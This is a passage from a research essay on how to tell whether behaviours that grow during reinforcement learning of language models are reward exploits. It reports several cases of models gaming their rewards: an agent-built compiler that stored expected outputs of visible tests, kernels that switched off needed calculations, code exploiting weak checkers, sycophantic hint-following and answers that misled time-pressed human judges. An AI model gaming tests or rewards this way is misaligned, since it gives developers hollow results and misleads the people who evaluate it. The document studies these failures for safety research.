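Valid calls therefore "fail" the dose-response test in the first two runs and pass it in the third, even though the trait is equally desirable in all three and every reward penalized invalid calls. The results differ because the third copy started with almost no invalid calls, and it made only 81 malformed calls out of 4.74 million during the whole run. Matching on starting frequency prevents this false contrast.

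Whether an intended trait appears to grow can also depend on how unfinished responses are scored. The search copy's average task score rose from 55.4% to 61.8% when attempts that ran over the length limit were left out, but only from 47.6% to 47.9% when they counted as zero. Researchers should therefore score unfinished responses the same way for the suspect trait and its controls.

### Following a hint

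Controls should also include hitchhikers, which are traits that training can change even though the reward doesn't target them. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They varied how often the hints were right, from 10% to 90%, and also trained a version without hints. They ran each condition three times, with 100 updates per run.

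They measured sycophancy with 512 questions, each with two different wrong hints. The effect was how much more often the model picked a wrong answer when the hint suggested it than when the hint suggested another wrong answer. At the end of training, this effect was near zero in models that had seen no hints or had seen hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time. Models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint.

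The reward tilt explains the pattern well. For a model that guesses at random among four options, an answer that matches the hint is correct with probability h, the accuracy of the hints. Any other answer is correct with probability (1 − h)/3. The tilt is the difference between the two:

| Hint accuracy in training | Tilt toward matching the hint, for a random guesser | Follows wrong hints after training |
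|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.20 | almost never |
| 25% | 0 | almost never |
| 50% | 0.33 | almost always |
| 75% | 0.67 | almost always |
| 90% | 0.87 | almost always |

The real model may not have guessed at random, so the tilts are illustrative. Averaging them over prompts is valid here because nothing in a prompt indicates whether its hint is right. Every row used the same reward function, starting model and number of updates, so only the training questions determined whether sycophancy grew.

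Soubki and colleagues treat hint-following as a hitchhiker because the reward didn't target it. Hint-following is less clear-cut than the cooking assistant's use of grams, because following a good hint does make an answer more likely to be right. Whether it is an exploit depends on what the developer wanted, which doesn't change the curve. If the developer only wanted correct answers to questions like those in training, the reward scored these responses appropriately. Hint-following is an exploit if the developer wanted a model that does the arithmetic, because the reward then scored these responses too highly.

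The second experiment offers a useful way to choose controls. The researchers trained another small model on grade-school word problems and tracked features, which are patterns of activity inside the network that a separate tool had extracted. They measured each feature's correlation with the reward at the start, then followed the five with the highest correlation, the five with the lowest and five near zero. Over 20 updates, the highest-correlation features generally rose and the lowest-correlation features generally fell, mostly in the first three to five updates. The near-zero features stayed close to their initial levels overall, though some moved temporarily.

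The reward depended only on whether the final answers were correct, yet a dose-response test would probably label most of the first group as exploits. The researchers didn't need to know what the features represent, so some may help solve the problems and others may only be correlated with features that do. The experiment also shows a risk in matching, since a correlation measured at the start can change during training. Most of the features stopped moving while the share of correct answers was still rising, so it makes sense to measure the reward tilt again at later doses.

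### Longer answers

Response length is the best-known example of a trait whose growth people interpret differently. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly on a base model, and its responses got steadily longer. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) quotes DeepSeek's researchers, who call this "intrinsic adaptation" and link it to strategies such as reflecting on earlier steps and exploring alternative solutions. If they are right, length is an intended trait, or at least a by-product of one.

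*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pointed to another cause. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is positive if the response scored above the average for its prompt and negative if it scored below. It then divides the advantage by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. Long wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token, like the cooking assistant's long bad recipes. Among correct answers, the division favors short ones.

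They removed this division, along with a second adjustment that gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions, and called the result Dr. GRPO. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with each algorithm. Responses grew longer as reward rose under both. Under GRPO, they kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their length and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter. So part of the growth seems to come from the reward and part from the algorithm. Because Dr. GRPO changes two things, the comparison doesn't show how much of the growth is due to the division alone.

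Other evidence on the length term is mixed:

- *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from both correct and incorrect responses than when it learned only from correct ones. This fits the idea that wrong answers drive the growth.
- *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when GRPO trained one small base model. The bias would produce this pattern, but so would hard problems that take longer and fail more often.
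- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias is minor in GRPO because the pushes from correct and incorrect responses roughly balance. It finds a larger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that works with the probability of a whole response.

Responses don't always get longer during training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the median response of two models got shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), length fell almost to zero under ordinary GRPO. Under the paper's own reward with its length penalty removed, length grew without limit, and correctness did not improve to match.

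Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, looked at questions that a model already answered correctly on every attempt when training began. All responses to such a question get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and GRPO does not directly train the model to lengthen them. The responses still got longer. Words such as "however" and "wait", which often open a new round of reasoning, became more common on both easy and hard questions, but increased more on the hard ones. The habit probably spread from the hard questions, where it helps.

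To fix this, they cut off unusually long responses during training, but only on questions where every sampled response was correct. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 43.1% of a set of competition problems, averaging 3,342 tokens. An earlier model trained from the same starting point on related data solved 40.3%, averaging 9,430. Much of the earlier model's length was evidently unnecessary for that level of accuracy.

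Length is still useful. *Dynamics-Predictive Sampling for Active RL Finetuning of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats response length as a strong correlate of reasoning ability and suggests that longer outputs may partly explain its better results. But it also reports that models write excessively long responses to problems they can't solve, often close to the length limit, so a long response can be a sign of either careful work or being stuck.

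Length is also harder to interpret in agents, because it can include text the model didn't write. When *K2-Horizon*'s developers trained the search copy, its attempts grew by about 8,300 tokens, but the model wrote only about 1,000 of them. Its tools returned the rest. Anyone who uses length as a trait should at least separate what the model writes from what it reads, and track correct and incorrect responses separately.

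### How much growth should change a verdict

A likelihood ratio can summarize the evidence so far. It is the probability of seeing the trait grow if it is an exploit, divided by the probability of seeing it grow if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds of an exploit by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the curve.

Controls can estimate the second probability. All seven of OpenAI's traits scored higher than in the baseline. In the K2-Horizon runs, valid tool calls became more common in two of three cases, and average task scores rose in all three. In total, 12 of 13 intended traits increased, or 11 if unfinished search attempts count as failures. The true rate for intended traits in general is probably lower, because developers rewarded most of these directly, and a trait they want but reward only weakly is less likely to grow.

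Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of exploits and 80% of intended traits grow. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. Now take 1,000 traits, of which 30% are exploits and the rest are intended:

| | Grew | Did not grow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Intended traits | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Share that are exploits | 34% | 10% | 30% |

If a trait grows with optimization, the probability that it is an exploit rises only from 30% to 34%. A lack of growth is more informative and lowers the probability from 30% to 10%, because intended traits fail to grow four times as often as exploits do.

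The result depends heavily on how often intended traits grow. If only half of them did, growth would raise the probability that a trait is an exploit to 45%, and if only a fifth did, to 67%. A handful of controls is too few to estimate this rate precisely. If 8 out of 10 grow, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which puts the probability of an exploit anywhere from 29% to 48%. Even at the top of that range, the trait is slightly more likely not to be an exploit.

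Hitchhikers change the figure slightly. If 20 percentage points of the 70% are hitchhikers, and half of those grow, observing growth raises the probability of an exploit to 36%.

All of this assumes that the investigator chose the trait before seeing its curve. If they chose it because it grew, the ratio is 1. Every trait they test will have grown, whether or not it is an exploit, so they learn nothing by observing the growth again. This may be the usual case in practice. For example, users complain that a new version of a chatbot flatters them more than the old one did, and an investigator then confirms that flattery rose during training. The growth helped prompt the investigation, so it should count, if at all, in the prior. Sharma and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they tracked three forms of sycophancy and reported those that fell as well as those that rose.

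### The test as a screen

A defender of the dose-response test can accept these numbers and still find the test useful. If a trait grows over a training run while the prompts, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and sampling settings stay fixed, training is probably the source of the increase. If flattery is equally common at the start and the end, the developer should look first at earlier training or the system prompt. On this view, developers can use the test to narrow down where a trait comes from, but need other checks to determine whether it is an exploit.

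This is a good argument, and the test is better at this job than at identifying exploits, but it requires checkpoints from every stage. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero, already wrote self-reflections such as "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflects more often, so training increased the habit, but someone who saw only the finished model might have thought that training created it. They also found that responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

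*K2-Horizon* shows how to separate the effects of the training stages. Its developers gave successive versions of the largest model tasks in a live computer terminal and counted attempts in which the model got stuck sending interrupt or exit commands for at least five turns in a row. This happened in 12.9% of attempts before reinforcement learning, 11.6% after it, and under 1% once the model had started learning from example solutions. Someone comparing only the first and last versions could easily have credited reinforcement learning with the improvement.

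Over the same period, the number of responses per attempt that the terminal software rejected for their format rose from 1.49 to 3.26 after reinforcement learning, then fell to 0.11 in the released model. The developers think the number probably rose because the reward didn't cover that format. If so, the screen would correctly trace an unwanted change to reinforcement learning, but there would be no exploit to find. The model tested after reinforcement learning also combines several separately trained copies, so the merging may have contributed.

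The screen is much weaker as a way to narrow down a list of suspected exploits. In the example with 1,000 traits, it would leave 845 for further investigation and clear only 155, including 15 exploits.

The screen can also wrongly clear traits, because a flat curve may only mean that a trait had no room to grow or never appeared during training. And a developer who investigates only growing traits would never ask whether the reward sufficiently penalized a declining one, such as making up citations.

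## Compare the trait with independent judgments of quality

A trait that grows may or may not deserve the reward it earns. A researcher can check by comparing how much the proxy reward and a gold judgment favor it. A gold judgment is a judgment of quality that the model hasn't been optimized against and that is closer than the proxy to what the developer wants, such as the verdict of careful expert readers or the results of hidden tests. Regardless of how much the trait grew, it is probably intended if the two favor it about equally, and probably an exploit if the proxy favors it much more.

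### Making pairs that differ in one trait

Because the reward tilt also reflects other traits that tend to accompany flattery, the check needs pairs of responses to the same prompt that differ only in flattery. Such pairs are rare in ordinary data, so researchers have a language model write them.

A single rewrite isn't enough to isolate a trait's effect on a reward model's score, as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed in *RATE* with an experiment on movie reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then had GPT-4o change how each review began, and GPT-4o also fixed the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, and a before-and-after comparison suggested that the reward model penalized opening vowels. When GPT-4o rewrote the same review again to restore the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. *RATE* therefore compares the first rewrite with the second,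 because GPT-4o has cleaned up both. Measured this way, the effect of an opening vowel stayed near zero however many typos the researchers had added.

For real reward models, sorting existing responses by length gave a much larger estimate of length's effect on reward than the double rewrite did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the well-known "length bias" may come from the cruder sorting method.

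A check on flattery could go as follows:

1. Draw one response to each of 400 prompts from a saved checkpoint.
2. Have a language model add flattery to each response that lacks it and remove it from each response that has it, changing nothing else. Then have it reverse the change, and keep the two rewrites as the pair.
3. Score both versions with the proxy, and record which one scores higher and by how much.
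4. Show each pair in random order to judges who don't know which checkpoint it came from or which trait is under study. Count a tie as half a win for each version.
5. Repeat with responses from checkpoints at other doses, using the same rewriter and judges.

Repeating the comparison during training matters because the responses change, even if the reward model stays fixed. Early on, flattery may be a friendly half-sentence that judges rate as highly as the reward model does. Later, it may fill a paragraph, and a reward model trained on friendly half-sentences may still score it highly when judges do not. Checking only the starting model would miss this disagreement.

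Reporting added and removed flattery separately is also useful, since Reber and colleagues found that the two effects can differ substantially. Removing flattery from responses that have it shows how much reward the current model gets from it, while adding it to responses without it shows what further training could reinforce.

Reber and colleagues rewrote 25,000 movie reviews twice for only about $60. But no rewrite changes exactly one thing, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats ideal pairs as unattainable and language-model rewrites as approximations. Rewriting twice cancels side effects only if they are the same in both directions and contribute additively to the reward. Flattery can violate the first condition, because adding compliments makes a response longer and removing them makes it shorter. The researcher should therefore measure length and accuracy in both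 versions, and discard or repair pairs that differ too much.

### An example with 400 pairs

Suppose a researcher tests two traits that grew equally during training, flattering the user and checking an answer before giving it:

| Trait | Proxy scores it higher | Judges prefer it | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 3.4 points |
| Checking | 70% | 68% | 2 points | 3.3 points |

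The standard error for flattery is the square root of (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 400, or 0.034. The gap for flattery is about seven standard errors, far too large to be due to chance, while the gap for checking is well under one standard error. The formula assumes that the proxy's and the judges' choices on a pair are unrelated. If they tend to agree, the true standard error is smaller.

A small gap doesn't show that the reward is right. The 95% confidence interval for checking runs from about −4 to 8 points, so the proxy could still overvalue checking somewhat. The researcher would need about 1,400 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

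Careless judging can also create a gap. If judges guess on 40% of the pairs, a trait that careful judges would prefer 70% of the time gets only 62%, and the reward appears to overvalue it by 8 points. Random guessing moves results toward 50% but not past it, so it can't explain the result for flattery, where the proxy and the judges are on opposite sides of 50%. Showing judges some pairs twice, with the order reversed, gives an estimate of how often they guess.

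If the proxy's percentage is close to 50% and the average difference in score is near zero, the proxy gives flattery no advantage, and the growth in flattery probably has another cause. The average difference is needed as well as the percentage because a few heavy penalties can outweigh many narrow wins, as in the earlier example of grotesque flattery.

### The check on real reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They made 100 pairs for each trait with the double-rewrite method, then scored them with four reward models trained on the same human preference data and with three large language models as judges. They also collected three human judgments per pair.

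List formatting looked like the intended trait in the example. The reward models favored the version with lists in 89.5% of pairs, which matched the human rate. Someone who looked only at the models' figure could easily have reported a bias. Vagueness and jargon looked more like exploits, since the reward models favored both traits much more often than people did and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

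For sycophancy, the reward models and people favored the sycophantic version at similar rates. However, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on about 40% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The reward models could therefore be making large errors in both directions that cancel out in the average. For example, a reward model might overvalue agreement when the user is wrong and undervalue it when the user is right. Analyzing those cases separately would help.

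Two features of the study limit what it shows about training. GPT-4o wrote the responses, so the results don't show how the reward models score responses from a model optimized against them. Some pairs also differ in more than the intended trait. In the paper's sample pair for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise, while the long one also mentions jogging and suggests at least 30 minutes a day. A reader might have preferred the long answer for its advice rather than its length.

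Human judgments are the main expense. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid $1 per submission, and each took about four minutes. At that rate, three judgments on each of 400 pairs would cost about $1,200 per dose, and experts would cost far more.

### Why a gap in overall scores says less

Comparing the model's average proxy reward with its average gold score takes less work because it requires no rewriting. But the gap between them depends on the units and zero points of the two scales, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A constant added to every proxy score widens the gap but gives optimization nothing to exploit, and it cancels out when scores are compared within a pair.

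An overall gap also doesn't show which trait caused it. If flattery and made-up citations both became more common while gold scores fell, either could be the cause. Gold scores can even rise while the proxy scores flattery too highly, as average quality did in the earlier example with checking and flattery.

Wahi describes a case in which the developer could tell which trait had raised a system's approval rate. After automated edits to the system's instructions, an AI judge approved 80.0% of its explanations, up from 23.1%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but its precision at identifying defects, the actual task, hadn't changed. Swapping the vocabulary in otherwise identical explanations would directly test whether it caused the increase.

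### Hollow speedups in code

Studies of programming agents mostly use overall gaps, since hidden tests easily provide a gold judgment. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) includes an earlier study in which agents improved programs over 100 steps of search. The dose was the number of steps, and the models' weights didn't change. In 43 of the tasks, the agent had to speed up a kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics processor. The proxy was the kernel's speed when it ran alone, and the gold measure was how fast an entire AI model trained with the new kernel. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel ran faster alone but the full training run was no faster or failed.

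The share of kernel tasks with a proxy gain but no real gain rose from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. Zhao and colleagues say this suggests that early steps capture most of the legitimate gains and later steps increasingly select exploits.

That may be right, but the increase alone doesn't establish it. Suppose two-thirds of all proxy gains were hollow at every step, and the share of tasks with any proxy gain rose from 40% to 87%. The share of all tasks with hollow gains would then rise from about 27% to 58%, even though later gains were no more likely to be hollow than earlier ones. Reporting the fraction of proxy gains that were hollow at each step would be more informative.

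A hollow gain can also come from a legitimate improvement that is too small to measure, rather than from an exploit. Some agents exploited the measurement, for example by switching off calculations needed for training or by tuning a kernel to a narrow range of input sizes. But if an operation takes 2% of the training time, a legitimate kernel that runs twice as fast saves only 1%, which measurement noise can easily hide. To separate these cases, a researcher could undo the suspicious change, leave the rest of the kernel alone, and measure both speeds again. Comparing two versions of code this way doesn't require human judges.

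The main *SpecBench* experiments show the same ambiguity on a larger scale. Agents built 30 programs, such as databases and compilers, using visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests combined the features. One agent, asked to write a compiler, stored the expected outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

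Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the features worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones because its code for grouping results couldn't read columns created by its code for joining tables. Zhao and colleagues include this failure in their "reward hacking gap", though they say it wasn't deliberate. The database may just be an unfinished attempt at a hard task. A sound database would also have passed the visible tests, so they didn't favor the faulty design.

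Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision without using these tests. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. The difference came almost entirely from invalid programs that the compiler wrongly accepted. Its developers had relied on another test suite, which contained only valid programs. The researchers count this as reward hacking too. But nobody optimized the compiler against the visible tests, so it can't have exploited them. It therefore also works as a control, and a gap of about 15 points on this task is weak evidence that an agent exploited the visible tests.

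### Reward gains on rejected answers

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether reward gains occur mainly on bad responses. They trained models with 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A larger model, which they call the oracle, labeled each response as reward hacking or not. They gave it the image, the question, the question's risk label and a reference answer, and did not use its judgments in this training.

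The simplest reward depended only on response length, repetition, and whether the model refused when it should. With this reward, the oracle labeled 42.6% of the smallest model's responses to clear-cut questions as hacking, and 18.3% of the largest model's. With a reward that also compared each response to the reference answer, the figures were 25.5% and 11.9%.

The researchers then computed the same percentage among only those responses that earned more reward than the model's response before reinforcement learning. In a made-up example, the oracle rejects 40 of 100 responses. Reward rose on 60 of them, and the oracle rejects 27 of those 60 (45%) but only 13 of the other 40 (about 33%). The oracle is thus more likely to reject a response if its reward rose. The study found this pattern with both rewards, for the smallest and the largest model.

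This is better evidence of a flawed reward than a rising curve, because with a sound reward the gains should favor responses the oracle accepts. The paper also concludes that training created new failures, but the measure doesn't establish that, because it ignores whether the earlier response was also a failure. For example, if a model needlessly refused before training and refuses in fewer words afterward, the reward rises and the refusal counts as a newly rewarded failure. Labeling the earlier responses as well would show which failures were new.

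Because the reward was a published formula, anyone can check a trait by hand, without a judge. On a harmless question, the simplest reward gives 1.5 points for any response that isn't a refusal and 0.1 for exceeding five words, and subtracts 0.01 per word. Ignoring the repetition penalty, a vague six-word reply earns 1.54 points and a helpful 100-word answer earns 0.60, so the reward clearly overvalues brevity.

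The oracle is less independent than it could be. It is a Qwen3-VL model, like the models it judged, and its instructions defined hacking partly as needless or formulaic refusal. In a second set of comparisons, it scored responses from before and after training side by side and was told which came from the trained model. Yao, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may inherit the oracle's biases.

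### Two checkers for the same code

A proxy is easiest to compare with a gold judgment when both use the same scale. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the AI research group EleutherAI, describes a test environment with about 750 programming problems and 26 types of exploit. For each exploit, EleutherAI wrote an insecure checker with a known weakness, such as accepting any program that contains a certain comment. A secure checker without the weakness scored the same code, and the difference between the two scores is the error in the reward.

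The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in many variations. In the run they show, the gap between the checkers grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. If the reward rose by 50 points, for example, the gap rose by about 10 and the secure score by about 40, so most of the extra reward was for code that really worked. Because the environment was full of planted exploits, a researcher who saw only the rising reward might have guessed that most of the increase came from exploiting them.

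Even the gap overstated the exploitation, because many of the cases behind it were honest attempts with bugs that the insecure checker's tests happened to miss. Comparing pairs of programs that differ in only one feature can separate these bugs from planted exploits. The insecure checker passes an honest attempt with or without its bug, so the reward did nothing to encourage the bug. But when a program that doesn't work contains the special comment, the checker passes it and then fails it once the comment is removed, so the reward encourages the comment.

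The slow growth is weak evidence about models in general. EleutherAI had trouble getting Qwen models to exploit the checkers without telling them to look for exploits. After fine-tuning on examples of some exploits, GPT-OSS 20B used new ones in about 25% of cases without being asked, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

### When the judges are wrong

The check can fail if the judges share the proxy's bias. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language-model judges favored the sycophantic response in roughly 75–85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. If a researcher used such a model as the gold judgment for a proxy that favors flattery in 70% of pairs, the proxy would appear to undervalue flattery slightly. A language model can still be a useful judge, but the researcher should first compare its judgments with people's on pairs that test that trait.

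People have biases too, and the way the pairs are built can affect their judgments. In the data used to train the reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had it. In the rewritten pairs, people liked jargon less. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a trait stands out more when little else differs. A user who sees a single answer may not notice jargon or flattery that would annoy a judge comparing two near-copies.

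Wrong answers can also persuade judges. The best-known evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems, and hired people to judge the results. For the stories, judges had three minutes to consult a passage of about 5,000 tokens. After training, the approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the setup, but the answers were barely more accurate. Among questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, approval of the wrong answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when training used a reward model made for the task.

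The check would fail if the judges missed the same flaw as the proxy. Suppose the trait is quoting the story to support an answer, and many of the quotations are invented. The proxy might favor the trait in 70% of pairs and hurried judges in 68%, while judges who looked up the quotations would favor it in only 45%. An exploit would look like an intended trait if the comparison used the hurried judges.

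Later work casts doubt on what caused Wen's result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to work out correct answers, and the reward models had little basis for favoring them, but training could still favor convincing answers.

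Chandna and colleagues reran one setup with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. They then cut the stories again but kept the other changes. The model learned little, but its accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, so missing text alone doesn't explain the original pattern. They didn't repeat the study with human judges.

In *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen's team replied that cutting long inputs is common in practice, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to read it. Even so, a pipeline in which most questions are unanswerable is a poor guide to ordinary RLHF. The original study is much better evidence about judges, since people under time pressure approved more wrong answers from the trained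 model.

Gold judges therefore need more time or information than the proxy had. The researcher can also include answers from the model at each dose that are known to be wrong, and track how often judges accept them. If that rate rises with the dose, a shrinking gap between proxy and judges may only mean that the model has become more convincing. Judges stop being independent once someone uses their verdicts to choose which checkpoint to release, because that choice optimizes against them.

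### Whose judgment counts as gold

Competent judges can disagree with one another, and so can the groups a developer might ask. Raters may like an answer that users later regret following, and raters and users may both prefer something that the developer's written specification forbids. Calling a judgment "gold" doesn't settle whose standard it represents. Wahi argues that a study should state what its independent evaluation measures instead of treating it as the truth.

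Suppose a reward model favors agreeing with the user in 70% of pairs. New raters from the same pool favor it in 67%, and reviewers who apply the developer's specification favor it in 45%. The reward model overvalues agreement by 25 points relative to the specification, of which 22 come from the raters and only 3 from the reward model's error in predicting them. Because most of the gap comes from the raters, the developer would need different raters, better instructions for them, or another source of reward.

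*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinical answers' results in pairwise preferences with their scores on detailed criteria. The preferred answers tended to score lower on the safety-critical criteria and were systematically longer. A reward for longer clinical answers could therefore look justified if a developer used pairwise preferences as gold, but like a serious mistake if the developer used the safety criteria.

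Asking people what they value doesn't settle the question either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's stated preferences with the ratings they gave. Length was the feature most strongly associated with higher ratings, but the preference survey hadn't asked about it. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with ratings 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings.

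*JudgeProfile* (2026) distinguishes what judges perceive in two responses from how much weight they give it. To find out why judges disagree about a trait, a researcher can ask them which response flatters the user more, which is more accurate, and then which is better. If some judges didn't notice the flattery, clearer instructions or more time may bring them into agreement. If they all noticed it and some didn't mind, the researcher will only measure the split more precisely by hiring more judges, and the developer has to decide whether the model should flatter its users.

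## Check whether quality rises and then falls

The proxy reward can keep climbing after the responses have stopped getting better. To check for this, a researcher can have a gold judge score responses at each optimization dose and plot the average score against the dose. The turning point is the dose beyond which gold-judged quality falls while the proxy reward still rises. A fall is much more worrying than a rising count of flattery, because it means the model is getting worse by the gold judge's standard. But the curve reflects every change in the responses, so it takes more work to attribute the fall to one trait.

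In the idealized training described earlier, average quality changes with the dose at a rate equal to Cov(u, r), the covariance between real quality and proxy reward. Quality peaks where this covariance falls to zero. Before that point, higher-scoring responses to a prompt tend to be better than lower-scoring ones, and after it they tend to be worse. The covariance can change sign even if the reward model stays fixed, because training changes the responses.

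### The original curves

Gao and colleagues needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

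The gold score rose at first and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gain in gold score over the starting model:

- best-of-N: gain = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is different from the reward weight β in earlier sections. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears off.

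At the peak, the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

Suppose α = 0.6 and β = 0.15. Best-of-N then peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats of KL divergence or about 147 candidates per prompt. The gains below are in standard deviations of the gold score:

| Candidates per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
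|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.38 |
| 32 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.40 |

The peak is so flat that 32 and 1,000 candidates give the same quality. If gold scores vary as much at each dose as they do in the starting model, a researcher would need about 20,000 judged responses per dose to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 147 to 1,000 candidates. Detecting the fall from 147 to 60,000 candidates would take only about 400 responses per dose. Anyone who stopped at 32 candidates, as both best-of-N studies of sycophancy did, would see only the rise.

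With the same constants, quality under reinforcement learning would peak at d = e³, or about 400 nats, but in practice each method needs its own fitted constants.

The best-of-N formula has good support. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support, and it can't hold near the starting model, where it implies an infinite slope. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied this formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold judgment. It fit well, but a quadratic curve in d fit about as well. Since different formulas can fit the same data, a peak extrapolated beyond the measured doses is not much better than a guess.

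The location of the peak also depends on the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies had a smaller β, while language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports a larger version of the best-of-N experiment, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 candidates. The number of comparisons used to train the proxy varied from 600 to 300,000. The highest gain grew slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of that number, which is only 40% larger for 300,000 comparisons than for 600.

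### When a curve can turn

Optimizing an inaccurate reward doesn't always make quality fall. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals real quality plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of real quality on average. The proxy increasingly overstates the quality of the selected responses, but that quality never declines. Gao and colleagues attribute the falls they saw mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it stops helping.

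In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyze the possible shapes of the curve for methods such as best-of-N. Their "hacking threshold" is the setting beyond which true reward falls while proxy reward and KL divergence keep increasing. To analyze it, they rank the starting model's responses by proxy reward, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). Best-of-N selects a response of rank x with probability density N·x^(N−1).

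Their Theorem 1 covers any method with a single setting, such as N, that meets two conditions:

1. When the setting increases, the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one is strictly higher for higher-ranked responses.
2. The rate at which the logarithm of a response's probability changes with the setting is continuous in rank and strictly higher for higher-ranked responses.

Best-of-N meets both conditions. If the gold score is also bounded and never negative, then by the theorem average quality must keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or keep falling. Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows for a flawed reward that never causes a decline.

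The claim of a single turn needs another condition, which is that gold quality has at most one peak or dip across the proxy ranks. Suppose responses are good if they rank between 0.5 and 0.6 or above 0.999, and bad otherwise. The share of selected responses that are good is

0.6^N − 0.5^N + 1 − 0.999^N.

This is 10.1% for N = 1, 11.2% for N = 2, 1.4% for N = 12 and 63% for N = 1,000. Quality rises, falls and rises again. A researcher who stopped at N = 12 would conclude that heavy optimization lowers quality, even though most responses are good at N = 1,000.

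Heavy selection helps in this example because a large N gives most of the weight to the very top of the ranking. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) makes a similar point about training, arguing that performance depends on how accurate the proxy is among the best responses, not overall.

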